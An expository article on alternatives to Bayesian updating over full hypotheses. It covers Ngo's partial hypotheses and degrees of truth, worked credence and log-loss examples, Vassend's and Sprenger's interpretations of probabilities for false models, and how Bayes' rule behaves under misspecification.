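# Partial Hypotheses and Degrees of Truth as Alternatives to Bayesian Updating over Full Hypotheses

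## Bayesian updating over full hypotheses, and the proposal to replace it

Bayesian epistemology is a theory of how strongly a reasoner should believe things and how those beliefs should change with evidence. It is named after Thomas Bayes, whose 1763 essay contains some of its core ideas. In its standard form, a reasoner spreads belief over a list of rival hypotheses, exactly one of which is true, and shifts belief towards those that best predicted the evidence. Scientific theories don't fit this form well. Most describe only a small part of the world, many can be true together, and physicists know that some of the best are wrong in places. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, has proposed that a reasoner instead hold many incomplete theories at once and grade models by how close they are to the truth.

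### One update, with numbers

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* starts from a set of possibilities that are mutually exclusive (no two can hold together) and jointly exhaustive (at least one must hold). A proposition is true or false in each possibility, so it can be treated as the set of possibilities in which it is true. A credence is a degree of belief in a proposition, expressed as a number from 0 to 1. Someone who is 80% confident that it will rain has a credence of 0.8 in rain. Credences in the possibilities must be non-negative and sum to 1, and the credence in any proposition is the sum of the credences in the possibilities it contains.

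Suppose a gardener finds an unlabelled packet of seeds that must be one of three varieties. Seeds of variety A germinate 90% of the time, seeds of B 60% and seeds of C 30%, and within a variety, seeds germinate independently of one another. Based on what the shop usually stocks, the gardener starts with credences of 0.5 in A, 0.3 in B and 0.2 in C, which are called the prior. The probability of an observation given a hypothesis is called the likelihood, and the credences after the observation are called the posterior. The gardener sows one seed, and it germinates.

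| Variety | Prior | Likelihood | Prior × likelihood | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.9 | 0.45 | 0.652 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.6 | 0.18 | 0.261 |
| C | 0.20 | 0.3 | 0.06 | 0.087 |
| Total | 1.00 | | 0.69 | 1.000 |

Each posterior is the product in its row divided by 0.69, the total of the products. In symbols, for hypotheses $H_1, \dots, H_n$ and evidence $E$, Bayes' rule is

$$P(H_i \mid E) = \frac{P(E \mid H_i)\,P(H_i)}{\sum_j P(E \mid H_j)\,P(H_j)}$$

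If a second seed fails to germinate, the likelihoods are 0.1, 0.4 and 0.7, and the same procedure gives credences of about 0.28, 0.45 and 0.26. B now has the highest credence, although A began well ahead.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the same operation, which philosophers call conditionalization, as striking out and rescaling. Before the first sowing there are six possibilities, since each of the three varieties is paired with either germination or failure. When the seed germinates, the gardener sets the credence in the three failure possibilities to zero and scales up the other three, which held 0.69 of the credence, until they sum to 1, keeping the ratios among them the same.

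### What the calculation needs from its hypotheses

A full hypothesis gives a probability to every possible observation and excludes all its rivals. The three varieties qualify only because the example is so small, with nothing to observe except germination. Different steps of the calculation rely on different parts of this definition, and they fail in different ways when hypotheses don't meet it.

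The hypotheses must be mutually exclusive for the gardener's column totals to be valid. Suppose the list also includes "the packet got damp in storage", with a credence of 0.4. A damp packet can hold any variety, so the four credences sum to 1.4, and the column of products counts a damp packet of variety A twice. Its total is no longer the probability that a seed germinates, so dividing by it doesn't give the updated credences. The gardener can restore exclusivity by replacing the four entries with six combinations (A and damp, A and dry, and so on), if someone can supply a germination rate for each.

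The division requires the hypotheses to be exhaustive. Suppose the gardener reserves a credence of 0.1 for the catch-all, the proposition that none of the listed hypotheses is true, and shrinks the other three in proportion. Nobody knows how likely a seed of an unlisted variety is to germinate; the probability could be anything from 0 to 1. The posterior for A therefore lies somewhere between 0.56 and 0.65 after the first seed, and between 0.17 and 0.28 after the second. By then the credence in the catch-all could be as high as 0.41, because some unimagined hypothesis might have predicted exactly this sequence. The gardener can no longer calculate an exact credence for any hypothesis, but can still compare the listed ones. After the first seed, A is still two and a half times as credible as B, because that ratio depends only on their own priors and likelihoods.

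The most basic requirement is that each hypothesis give a likelihood for every observation, because otherwise the third column can't be filled in. "The packet came from the coastal supplier" might be true and worth knowing, but it implies no germination rate. Scientific laws are often like this. A reader commenting on *Towards a formal scientific epistemology*, one of Ngo's later posts, gave the example of the conservation of energy, which doesn't tell you the half-life of tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen. Such a law is a partial hypothesis, meaning that it makes claims about some matters but not others, and can be true together with other partial hypotheses.

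### Solomonoff induction, the extreme case

One way to meet all these requirements at once is to put every hypothesis on the list. Ray Solomonoff worked out such a scheme in the 1960s. It treats everything the reasoner will ever observe as one long string of 0s and 1s, and every computer program that could print such a string as a hypothesis. A program $n$ bits long gets a prior weight of $2^{-n}$, so each extra bit halves the weight. A 10-bit program starts with 1/1,024 and a 13-bit program with 1/8,192. When a new bit arrives, the reasoner removes the programs that printed the wrong one and rescales the weights of the rest. The probability that the next bit will be a 1 is the share of the remaining weight held by programs that print a 1 next.

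The programs are rival hypotheses because the reasoner assumes that one of them is producing the data, and the list is exhaustive as long as a program could produce the world. However, no computer can run the scheme exactly, partly because there is no general method for telling which programs will keep printing and which will hang forever.

Ngo argues in *Against strong bayesianism*, written by April 2020, that the amount of computation Bayesian updating requires is a sign of a deeper problem. To update on a piece of evidence, such a reasoner has to work out how each candidate universe unfolds until the evidence appears, and Ngo doubts that this counts as thinking at all. He compares the reasoner to Blockhead, the philosopher Ned Block's imaginary machine that consists only of a gigantic lookup table. With the right entries, Blockhead could act like a superintelligence for a million years,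 but we would learn very little about reasoning by examining it.

One commenter on the post replied with a comparison to the Carnot engine, physicists' abstract model of a maximally efficient heat engine. Writing down thermodynamic equations does not itself improve a car, but engineers benefit from knowing the ideal, and people can likewise draw rules of thumb from Solomonoff's scheme, such as a preference for simple hypotheses. This is a fair defence of having an ideal, but it is less help to somebody with an incomplete theory. In a dialogue in *Against strong bayesianism* that addresses this difficulty, a literal-minded learner asks whether every hypothesis should describe the entire universe, as an ideal Bayesian's would. The Bayesian teacher answers that this is far too hard for a human. The learner then settles for incomplete hypotheses with a probability for each, and the conversation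 moves on without any rule for how those probabilities should fit together.

### Loss

Machine learning researchers usually judge a model by its loss, a number that measures how badly a prediction matched what happened. Log loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual outcome, measured in bits if the logarithm is base 2. If the model gave the actual outcome a probability of 0.5, the loss is 1 bit. At 0.25 it is 2 bits, and at 1 it is zero.

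For the gardener's two seeds, variety A's forecasts gave 0.9 to the germination and 0.1 to the failure, for a total log loss of 0.15 + 3.32 = 3.47 bits. The total is 0.74 + 1.32 = 2.06 bits for B and 1.74 + 0.51 = 2.25 bits for C. Most of A's loss comes from the seed that failed, because log loss penalizes confident mistakes heavily.

By Bayes' rule, a hypothesis with a total log loss of $L$ bits has a posterior proportional to its prior times $2^{-L}$, because $2^{-L}$ is the probability it assigned to the data. In Solomonoff's scheme, if programs may output probabilities, a program of length $n$ bits has a posterior proportional to $2^{-(n+L)}$, so the best hypothesis has the smallest sum of length and loss. Bayesians therefore already rank models by log loss. The difference is that one can compute a model's loss without assuming that the model is true, that its competitors are false, or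 that the list of models contains everything worth considering.

### Ngo's proposal

Ngo put the proposal most compactly in a reply to a reader. He had been criticising the reasoning of "rationalists", an online community centred on the site LessWrong that takes Bayesian reasoning as its model of good thinking. The reader asked how the alleged mistakes could be expressed in Bayesian language at all, given that priors, evidence and posteriors are fundamental to how probability works. Ngo answered that the mistakes "somewhat" could be, with two changes.

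One of Ngo's proposals is to talk about partial hypotheses instead of full ones. A reasoner can give each partial hypothesis a credence and update it on evidence, but cannot have a prior over them, because "several of them can be true at once". Ngo denies only that the credences in different theories are shares of a single total, not that a reasoner has some credence in a theory before the next experiment. Someone can have a credence of 0.95 in the conservation of energy and 0.95 in the common ancestry of living things without being confused, even though the two add up to 1.9.

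The other change is to talk about models with degrees of truth as well as hypotheses with degrees of likelihood. A model is a structure, such as a set of equations or a trained network, used to represent part of the world. Its degree of truth is how close it is to being true, not how confident anyone is in it. Ngo's example is general relativity, which he considers strictly false but very close to the truth. He calls this more of a machine learning approach to epistemology, which aims for "a set of models with low combined loss on the ground truth".

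A person could accept partial hypotheses without accepting degrees of truth, or the reverse, because a partial hypothesis may be exactly true, and a model that predicts everything may be a good approximation even if it is false in every detail.

The phrase "combined loss" can also be read in more than one way, and the readings give very different results in the seed example. If the losses of the members are added up, the set containing models A and C scores 3.47 + 2.25 = 5.73 bits (summed before rounding). If the members' forecasts are instead pooled with a plain average, the set gives 0.6 to the germination and 0.4 to the failure, for a loss of 2.06 bits, which is lower than either member's loss alone. Adding up losses penalises a set for every extra member, however useful. Ngo elsewhere describes an ideal reasoner as holding many theories that concentrate on different domains. This fits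 the pooled reading better, although a plain average is probably too crude a way to pool theories that make no predictions on most questions.

### The Bayesianism that Ngo rejects

In a longer essay Ngo breaks Bayesianism into five claims about how one should ideally reason:

1. Reasoning deals in propositions, each of which is either true or false (he labels this classical logic).
2. Each proposition receives a credence (probabilism).
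3. The credence represents a subjective degree of belief in the proposition's truth (subjectivism).
4. At each point in time the credences obey the axioms of probability (static rationality).
5. Over time they change by Bayes' rule, applied to new evidence (rigid empiricism).

Ngo's labels do not always match other people's. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, for instance, uses "Probabilism" for the requirement that credences obey the probability axioms.

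Well-known alternatives to Bayesianism each drop a claim further down the list. Traditional epistemologists often work with all-or-nothing knowledge instead of credences. Frequentists tie probabilities to long-run frequencies, which are facts about the world, not about anyone's beliefs. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) introduced Garrabrant induction, a method for assigning probabilities to logical statements that lets credences violate the probability axioms as long as they come to obey them in the limit. Radical probabilists allow a reasoner to change credences just by thinking for longer, without applying Bayes' rule to any evidence. Ngo instead disputes the claim at the top of the list, that reasoning deals in propositions with only two truth values. Some Bayesian foundations rest quite directly on that claim. For example, one argument for the probability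 axioms measures the accuracy of a credence by its distance from the proposition's truth value, which must be 1 or 0, so a theory that is only nearly true is assigned 0.

The case for partial hypotheses does not obviously need such a drastic step. On the standard definition, a partial hypothesis is a proposition, or set of possibilities. Orthodox Bayesians already give credences to overlapping propositions, by summing over the complete possibilities in each one. So the disagreement is over whether a reasoner who has only partial theories must be treating them, even in principle, as summaries of a distribution over complete descriptions of the world.

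Ngo objects to "strong" Bayesianism, not to Bayesian statistics as a set of techniques. *Against strong bayesianism* borrows the term from another writer, who distinguishes the "weak" view that the Bayesian machinery is very often the right tool for the job from the "strong" view that it is the single correct way to do statistics, science and inductive inference in general. Ngo quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, LessWrong's founder, as holding that Bayesian probability theory will account for the failures and successes of whatever approximation a reasoner adopts. A statistician can fit a Bayesian model to clinical data without believing this, and the success of such models is only weak evidence for the strong view.

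Ngo would keep Bayesianism as a special case of epistemology. He argues that it applies when people have already constructed all the relevant hypotheses, exactly one is fully true, the rest are equally false, and people only need to choose among them. The seed packet and guessing a stranger's name are examples. In such cases, it makes sense to count evidence in bits, each of which rules out half of the remaining possibilities. Ngo thinks counting in bits doesn't make sense for discovering theories. He argues that if every doctorate in fundamental physics had supplied even one usable bit about how to unite quantum physics with general relativity, physicists would have finished the job many times over.

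The arithmetic of that argument is loose because it depends on how many bits it would take to single out the unknown theory. A Bayesian can also answer that the evidence may have been sufficient for decades, and that the hard part is finding a theory that fits it. But this answer concedes most of Ngo's point, because an ideal reasoner that already has every hypothesis never has to find the theory. Ngo's own position also has a gap. He admits that his essay does not define a degree of truth, but says he would still rather be "vaguely right than precisely wrong".

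## What a probability means when the hypothesis is known to be false

If general relativity is false but nearly true, as Ngo believes, it is hard to say what credence anyone should have in it. The argument has five steps:

1. A credence in a theory is a degree of confidence that the theory is true.
2. General relativity conflicts with quantum mechanics, so it is not strictly true.
3. People who know this should have a credence in general relativity of 0, or very close to 0.
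4. Newton's and Aristotle's theories of motion are not strictly true either, so they should get the same credence.
5. Credences therefore can't tell us that general relativity is better than Newton's theory, or that Newton's is better than Aristotle's.

The examples come from Ngo's *Why I'm not a Bayesian* (2024). Ngo thinks it would be absurd to call general relativity simply false, because it captures so much of how the physical world works. He places Newton's theory further from the truth, Aristotle's much further, and animism further still.

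If general relativity and quantum mechanics conflict, at least one of them is false, but it could be quantum mechanics. Physicists widely expect general relativity to break down at very small scales, though, and the argument doesn't depend on this case. Nobody thinks Newton's or Aristotle's theory is exactly true, and Newton's is clearly better.

### A credence of 0 never moves

Whether the credence is exactly 0 or only close to it makes a difference. If the prior for a hypothesis $H$ is 0, then for any evidence $E$ that has a positive probability,

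$$P(H \mid E) = \frac{P(E \mid H) \times 0}{P(E)} = 0$$

In a dialogue in *Solutions to problems with Bayesianism*, one speaker uses Newtonian mechanics to predict the path of a rock, then throws it. The rock follows the predicted path, but the speaker believes that general relativity has replaced Newton's theory, so he becomes no more confident in Newton's theory, and a million more successful throws wouldn't change that. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy opens its tutorial on Bayesian epistemology with Arthur Eddington's test of general relativity. Eddington's result likewise could not raise the probability of general relativity for someone already certain that the theory is not strictly true.

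A Bayesian could avoid this by giving each theory a tiny positive credence and comparing the sizes. Bayes' rule would then work normally, and the evidence could make general relativity a billion times more credible than Newton's theory. But this only compares how likely the theories are to be exactly true, and the theory more likely to be exactly true may not be the one closer to the truth. For example, at a random minute of the day, a stopped clock has a 1 in 720 chance of showing the right time. A clock that always runs a minute slow has no chance, but it is a better guide to the time because it is never off by more than a minute.

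### Vassend's interpretive problem

The same difficulty comes up in everyday statistics. In *New Semantics for Bayesian Inference*, the philosopher Olav Vassend (2018) calls it the "interpretive problem" and asks what it means to give a non-zero probability to a hypothesis that one knows to be false.

If a scientist's background knowledge implies that every hypothesis on a list is false, the probability axioms require each hypothesis to have a probability of 0. Anything the background knowledge implies must have a probability of 1, including the negation of each hypothesis, and the probabilities of a hypothesis and its negation must sum to 1. Scientists who spread a probability of 1 over such a list therefore violate the axioms, at least if the numbers are probabilities that the hypotheses are true.

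One of Vassend's examples is a formula that relates a tropical storm's maximum wind speed $Y$ to its minimum pressure $X$:

$$Y = \alpha(1010 - X)^n + \varepsilon$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is an error term, and meteorologists estimate $\alpha$ and $n$ from data. They justify the formula with physically impossible assumptions, so they know before measuring any storms that no values of $\alpha$ and $n$ give the true relationship. Linguists similarly draw family trees in which a language splits instantly into two that never influence each other again. Even the simplest hypothesis tests have this problem. *Conditional Degree of Belief and Bayesian Inference* (Sprenger, 2019) points out that the null hypothesis is usually that a treatment has no effect, when it almost certainly has a tiny one.

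Bayesians often defend their methods on the grounds that a prior lets researchers use what they already know. If nobody can say what the prior means, it is unclear how researchers should use that knowledge to set it. Vassend suspects that this is partly why "default priors", which are not meant to include background information, are popular.

However, a false assumption in a calculation doesn't always cause the problem. *Bayesian Statistical Inference and Approximate Truth* (Vassend, 2016) gives the example of weighing an object on a scale, with the assumption that measurement errors follow a perfect bell curve. They don't, but the object still has a mass, so a credence that its mass is about 2 kg is a credence in something true or false. The credence may be misleading, though, if the errors are very different from a bell curve. In contrast, if a straight line is fitted to barometric pressure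 and rainfall but the real relationship is curved, there is no constant rate for the slope to match, so no value of the slope is correct.

This narrows the argument about general relativity. Astronomers who estimate the mass of the Sun with Newton's equations can have an ordinary credence in their answer. They face the interpretive problem when they ask how probable Newton's theory is, or which of two idealised theories is more probable.

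Some statisticians try to avoid the question. Andrew Gelman and Cosma Shalizi would not assign probabilities to models. They describe the probabilities inside a model as "regularization devices", meaning roughly that these probabilities stop estimates from following the noise in the data. Vassend calls this an admission of defeat, which seems harsh, since a statistician may never need a credence in a model. Richard Morey and two colleagues recommend stating odds between models instead, because they think models are neither true nor false. But as Vassend replies, odds of 5 to 1 between two things that cannot be true are no easier to interpret than probabilities.

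Adding a catch-all hypothesis to the list doesn't solve the problem either. Sprenger argues that if a model is highly idealised, nearly all the probability has to go to the catch-all. The probabilities of the listed hypotheses then stay at or near 0, before and after the evidence.

### Approximate truth needs a tolerance

The most natural reply is that a credence in general relativity is really a credence that the theory is approximately true. For example, the claim that the Earth's sea-level radius is 6,371 km everywhere is false, because the radius is about 6,378 km at the equator and 6,357 km at the poles. The largest error is about 14 km, so the claim is true to within 15 km but not to within 5 km. Adding a tolerance produces a new claim that is simply true or false, and we can assign it a credence in the usual way. If no tolerance is given, it is unclear what would make an "approximately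 true" claim false.

Theories need tolerances too, and the choice of tolerance determines whether it separates two theories. Mercury's orbit slowly rotates, and Newton's theory gets the rate wrong by about 43 arcseconds per century. General relativity accounts for this discrepancy almost exactly. Both theories pass if the tolerance is 60 arcseconds per century, but only general relativity passes if it is 1 arcsecond per century. A Bayesian could give a credence that a theory's error falls within each tolerance, which amounts to a probability distribution over the size of the error. This would be more informative than a single grade of "mostly true", and it wouldn't require any truth values besides true and false. However, it would cover only one quantity. Combining the errors in many quantities into an overall closeness to the truth is a separate problem, which philosophers study under the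 name of truthlikeness.

Vassend raises a different objection, that Bayes' rule can't update a list of approximate truths. Every whole-number value for Earth's radius from 6,364 to 6,371 km is true to within 15 km, so at that tolerance eight hypotheses are approximately true at once. At a tolerance of 5 km none is, because the equatorial and polar radii differ by 21 km. Vassend shows that when hypotheses differ by a continuous quantity and none is exactly true, typically either none is within the tolerance or infinitely many are, in which case they are no longer rivals. He also mentions two models of the atomic nucleus, one that treats it as a drop of liquid and one that arranges its particles in shells. The models contradict each other, but a physicist can be more than 50% confident that each is approximately true. On a list of exclusive hypotheses, their probabilities would then sum to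 more than 1.

Listing every combination worked for the damp seed packet, but it is harder to do for the eight radii. Each of the 256 combinations of passing and failing needs a likelihood, and it is hard to see where the likelihoods would come from. A surveyor who knows that 6,371 km is right to within 15 km can't tell from that how probable a particular measurement in Paris is.

A geodesist can avoid these problems by assigning probabilities to the Earth's actual radii at the equator and the poles, then adding up the probabilities of the cases in which a sphere is accurate to within 15 km. This calculation is orthodox, but it is possible only because geodesists have a better description of the Earth than a sphere. Physicists don't have a better theory to play the same role for general relativity, so the approximate truth reply is weakest in the case that prompted it.

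### Restricting a theory to a domain

Restricting Newton's theory to slow objects in weak gravity, as another reply does, still doesn't make it literally true. In Newton's theory, an object's momentum is its mass times its velocity, whereas in relativity the momentum of a moving object is slightly larger. The two formulas agree exactly only at zero speed. At 30 km per second, roughly the Earth's orbital speed, they differ by about one part in 200 million. At a tenth of the speed of light, they differ by about half a percent.

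A restricted claim can be true if it includes a tolerance as well as a domain. For instance, below 30 km per second, Newton's formula for momentum is correct to within one part in 100 million. A physicist can have a credence very close to 1 in that claim and apply it to a spacecraft without believing Newton's theory as a whole. Of the replies, this is probably the closest to how physicists talk about old theories.

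In a comment on *Why I'm not a Bayesian*, Mark Xu suggests building the restriction into the theory's predictions. Newtonian mechanics would include more random error, or noise, in its predictions for fast-moving objects. Similarly, "the shop is 500 m away" would mean a spread of distances centred on 500 m. This supplies a likelihood for every observation, so Bayes' rule can be applied again. But the noise is an idealisation too. At high speeds, Newton's formula always gives too low a momentum, rather than scattering randomly around the right value. The noisy version of the theory may be much less wrong than the original, but a strict Bayesian who knows about relativity should still give it a credence of 0.

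It can also be hard to find the limits of the domain without a better theory. Physicists know how the errors of Newtonian mechanics grow with speed because they can compare its predictions with those of relativity. In 1850 they could not have known where to add the noise. Similarly, physicists now expect general relativity to fail somewhere, but they have no accepted theory from which to calculate exactly where or by how much.

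### The best hypothesis of the set

A third way to keep the probabilities is to change the question from which hypothesis is true to which one is best. Vassend considers two versions of this idea and rejects the simpler one, in which a scientist replaces each hypothesis $H$ with the claim "$H$ is the best hypothesis on the list" and gives that claim a credence. These credences satisfy the probability axioms, but the new claims don't supply likelihoods. If a coin has a 0.3 chance of landing heads, the probability of heads on the next toss is 0.3, whatever happened on earlier tosses. If 0.3 is only the best value on a list that also contains 0.6, the true chance might be 0.1 or 0.4, so the probability of heads is unclear and the first toss is evidence about the second.

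Vassend's own version, which he calls the verisimilitude interpretation, keeps the original hypotheses and changes the meaning of the probabilities. It starts with a measure $v$ that ranks hypotheses by how similar they are to the truth. Then

$$P^v(H) = \text{the probability that } H \text{ has the highest } v \text{ on the list}$$

He rewrites the axioms to match. If it is certain that exactly one hypothesis on a list is closest to the truth, the probabilities over that list must sum to 1. Most lists have a closest hypothesis even if all their members are false, so scientists can assign non-zero probabilities to hypotheses known to be false without contradiction. The probability of $H$ depends on its competitors, because being closer to the truth than $H_2$ is different from being closer than $H_3$.

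A hypothesis's probability also depends on what the scientist is trying to do. Suppose an engineer designing a building to withstand storms decides to describe the relationship between pressure and wind speed with a straight line. The engineer knows that the true relationship is not a line, that wind speed changes only gradually with pressure, and what the wind speed is at one end of the range. A large error could bring the building down, so Vassend suggests ranking lines by their largest error in the range. Some steep lines then can't be the closest to the truth, and should get a prior of 0. But if the engineer ranked lines by their smallest error, any line that crossed the true curve would be perfect. Steep lines are more likely to cross it, so they should get a higher prior than gentle ones.

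The second measure is rather contrived, and many lines would tie for best, so the ordinary rules for adding probabilities wouldn't apply. But more sensible measures can also disagree. The sphere that minimizes the maximum error in the Earth's sea-level radius has a radius of about 6,367 km, halfway between the extremes. The sphere that minimizes the average squared error over the Earth's surface has a radius of about 6,371 km. A navigator and a climate scientist could reasonably choose different spheres.

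Vassend concludes from cases like this that if we give one known falsehood a higher probability than another, we must think it is better in some way. He argues that any ranking of false hypotheses reflects someone's interests, and that whether a probability is rational therefore depends partly on practical goals. Philosophers call this "pragmatic encroachment". Orthodox Bayesians represent goals in a separate utility function, which measures how good each outcome would be, and let only evidence and priors affect the probabilities.

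An orthodox Bayesian can reply that the navigator and the climate scientist are answering different questions. Once somebody specifies a measure, the credence that a given sphere is closest by that measure need not depend on anyone's interests. Vassend rejects this reply by insisting that $P^v(H)$ is an attitude to $H$ itself, not a credence in a claim about $H$. His argument relies heavily on this distinction, but it isn't clear that the distinction answers the reply. He criticises the statistician Stephen Walker for combining a prior over which hypothesis is closest with a likelihood calculated as if a hypothesis were true. Vassend's own interpretation uses the same symbol for both, but this doesn't explain why the likelihood should change our confidence about which hypothesis is closest.

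*New Semantics for Bayesian Inference* acknowledges at the end that the new interpretations might justify a different updating rule, because the standard arguments for conditionalization rely on the standard interpretation. With enough data, Bayes' rule usually favours the hypothesis with the smallest KL divergence from the truth (the extra log loss expected from predicting with it instead of with the true distribution). But the engineer may want the hypothesis with the smallest maximum error.

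In the original example, the verisimilitude interpretation only partly answers the argument. On a list of general relativity, Newton's theory and Aristotle's theory, general relativity would get a probability near 1, as it should, but the other two would both get a probability near 0. When a reader of *Why I'm not a Bayesian* brought up Vassend's proposals, Ngo objected that the second-best hypothesis might score arbitrarily badly. One can recover the order of the other two by removing general relativity from the list and recalculating, but this still doesn't show how far apart the theories are. And if someone adds a slightly improved version of general relativity to the list, the probability of the original version could fall from nearly 1 to nearly 0, even though its predictions are as good as before.

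### Supposing that the model is true

Sprenger, a philosopher at the University of Turin, treats these probabilities as credences under a supposition rather than as anyone's actual degrees of belief. A statistical model in his sense is a family of hypotheses that share some assumptions, such as that the tosses of a coin are independent. The probability of a hypothesis $H$ in a model $M$, written $P_M(H)$, is the credence you would have in $H$ if you supposed that one of the hypotheses in $M$ was exactly right. So you can have a high $P_M(H)$ while being certain that $H$ is false.

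He begins with likelihoods, where the idea is very plausible. The probability of rolling two sixes in two rolls of a fair die is 1/36, even if nobody has ever made a perfectly fair die. Suppose that one hypothesis gives a coin a 0.4 chance of heads and another gives it 0.9. They assign probabilities of 0.16 and 0.81 to two heads in a row, so this result favours the second hypothesis by about five to one. Everyone who makes these suppositions gets the same answer, whatever they think about the actual coin.

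Priors are different, because supposing that one of these two hypotheses is right doesn't tell you how probable each one is. Vassend objects that Sprenger gives no guidance on choosing priors. Sprenger welcomes the point, since subjective Bayesians already accept that reasonable people can have different priors. His account is compatible with several ways to choose them, including a rule that spreads probability as evenly as the model allows, a social convention that everyone with a stake in the result regards as impartial, and Vassend's own method.

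Vassend fills the gap by borrowing from David Lewis's theory of counterfactuals, statements about what would have happened if things had been different. On this approach, $P_M(H)$ is the probability that $H$ is true in the possible world most similar to ours in which one of the hypotheses is true. Any ranking of worlds by similarity produces a ranking of hypotheses by closeness to the truth, and vice versa, so Vassend concludes that Sprenger's interpretation and his own are equivalent. Niiniluoto (2021), in *Vassend on Verisimilitude and Counterfactual Probabilities*, agrees with the basic intuition but says the technical details need correction.

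If the equivalence holds, practical interests enter Sprenger's interpretation too. A world with perfectly straight pressure lines could resemble ours in many ways, and somebody has to decide which resemblances matter. Sprenger doesn't have to accept this, because he doesn't require priors to come from similarity. But then he explains what a prior means without explaining what would make one prior better than another.

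### Using the number to make a decision

Suppose a storm model gives a 2% probability of winds strong enough to destroy a bridge. Strengthening the bridge costs £1 million, and losing it would cost £40 million. At 2%, the expected loss is £0.8 million, so strengthening isn't worth the money. At 5%, the expected loss is £2 million, so it would be. The right decision can therefore depend on whether 2% is the engineer's real credence or only what it would be if the model were true.

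The probability calculus doesn't connect the two. If $E$ is the destructive wind and $M$ is the claim that some hypothesis in the model is exactly right, then

$$P(E) = P(E \mid M)\,P(M) + P(E \mid \neg M)\,P(\neg M)$$

The engineer knows that the model is false, so $P(M)$ is 0 and the first term disappears. The 2% figure has no effect on $P(E)$ unless the engineer has some reason to think the model is still a good guide to strong winds.

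Sprenger acknowledges this. He compares the statistician to an engineer who calculates a cannonball's path from gravity alone, then has to use experience and judgment to allow for air resistance. He does not answer the general question of how to get from a model to the world, and notes that non-Bayesian modellers face it too. This is a reasonable defence of Bayesian statistics as a way of working with models, but it is less satisfactory for Bayesian epistemology, which was supposed to provide a single number that both expresses a person's confidence and guides their choices. The reader who raised Vassend's proposals with Ngo similarly complained that it is unclear why anyone should maximise expected value with such probabilities.

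Vassend's probability is similarly limited because it doesn't measure the size of the error. A line could have a 90% probability of having the smallest maximum error whether that error is 2 metres per second or 20. The engineer would be better off with a 90% credence that the line is never wrong by more than 5 metres per second, because they could then add 5 to the forecast and build for that. This is a credence in approximate truth, with a tolerance chosen for the job. It can guide the decision in the ordinary way, but the engineer has to get it from something other than the posterior over lines, such as the model's record in past storms.

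## What Bayes' rule does when every hypothesis is false

Bayes' rule might still work well on false hypotheses, even if nobody can say exactly what the resulting probabilities mean. Statisticians call a set of hypotheses misspecified if it doesn't contain the true one, and they know a good deal about how Bayes' rule behaves on such sets. Some results are better for Bayesians than Ngo's argument suggests, but others are worse than most Bayesians expected.

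### A coin that fits neither hypothesis

Suppose a coin lands heads 60% of the time, but the only hypotheses on the list are that it does so 50% of the time and that it does so 80% of the time. Each has a prior of 0.5. KL divergence, named after Solomon Kullback and Richard Leibler, measures how far each hypothesis is from the truth. If $p$ gives the true probabilities of the outcomes and $q$ gives a hypothesis's probabilities, then

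$$D(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_x p(x) \ln \frac{p(x)}{q(x)}$$

This is the expected extra log loss from predicting with $q$ instead of $p$. It is zero if $q$ matches $p$ exactly and positive otherwise. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, which is about 1.44 bits. For the two hypotheses about the coin,

$$D(0.6 \,\|\, 0.5) = 0.6 \ln \frac{0.6}{0.5} + 0.4 \ln \frac{0.4}{0.5} \approx 0.020$$

$$D(0.6 \,\|\, 0.8) = 0.6 \ln \frac{0.6}{0.8} + 0.4 \ln \frac{0.4}{0.2} \approx 0.105$$

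The 50% hypothesis therefore has an advantage of about 0.085 nats per toss. If 100 tosses produce 60 heads, the advantage adds up to 8.45 nats, and the odds in its favour are

$$\frac{0.5^{100}}{0.8^{60} \times 0.2^{40}} = e^{8.45} \approx 4{,}700$$

The posterior for the 50% hypothesis is then about 0.9998. Anyone who read that number as an ordinary credence would be almost certain that the coin is fair, even though a 60% coin is 7.5 times as likely as a fair one to produce these data. Bayes' rule has correctly picked the better of the two hypotheses, but the posterior is this high only because the 80% hypothesis fits the data so much worse.

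"Better" here means closer in KL divergence, which can differ from other kinds of closeness. If the coin landed heads 65.5% of the time, 80% would be numerically nearer than 50%, but Bayes' rule would still eventually favour 50%. It would favour 80% only if the coin landed heads more than about 66.1% of the time, because the 80% hypothesis gives tails a probability of just 20%, so each tail counts heavily against it.

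The coin is an instance of a general result. Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, showed that under certain conditions the posterior eventually concentrates on a particular set of hypotheses, even if none of them is true. These are the hypotheses with the smallest KL divergence from the truth. If $D_{\min}$ is that smallest value, then after $n$ observations the posterior of any other hypothesis $H$ is roughly proportional to

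$$P(H)\, e^{-n\,(D(H) - D_{\min})}$$

so even a small disadvantage is eventually fatal. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics*, extended the result to much larger sets of hypotheses. Their conditions limit how complex the set can be and require enough prior probability near the best hypotheses.

### When two hypotheses are equally close

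Berk's set can contain more than one hypothesis, and he gave an example in which the posterior never settles down. Grünwald and van Ommen (2014), in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, describe a simple case in which the coin is fair and the two hypotheses, that it lands heads 20% or 80% of the time, are equally wrong.

Every head multiplies the odds for the 80% hypothesis by 4, and every tail divides them by 4, so the odds depend only on the number of heads minus the number of tails. With 55 heads in 100 tosses, the difference is 10 and the odds are $4^{10}$, or about a million to one, for the 80% hypothesis. With 45 heads, the 20% hypothesis is favored by the same odds. A fair coin gives a split at least this uneven in more than a third of all runs of 100 tosses.

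The difference between heads and tails performs a random walk. It drifts further from zero as the tosses continue, but it keeps returning to zero and changing sign. A Bayesian with these two hypotheses would therefore alternate forever between being nearly certain of one and nearly certain of the other. At most moments the posterior looks like the result of overwhelming evidence.

If one false hypothesis is slightly closer to the truth than the other, Bayes' rule comes to favor it, but more slowly than it would favor a true one. Suppose a coin lands heads 60% of the time, and the two hypotheses are that it lands heads 20% or 80% of the time. After 50 tosses, there is about a 10% chance that Bayes' rule favors the 20% hypothesis, which would almost never happen if the 80% hypothesis were true. The delay does little harm with only two hypotheses, but with an enormous number of them, some bad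 hypothesis is likely to be favored by luck at any given time.

### A guarantee that needs no true hypothesis

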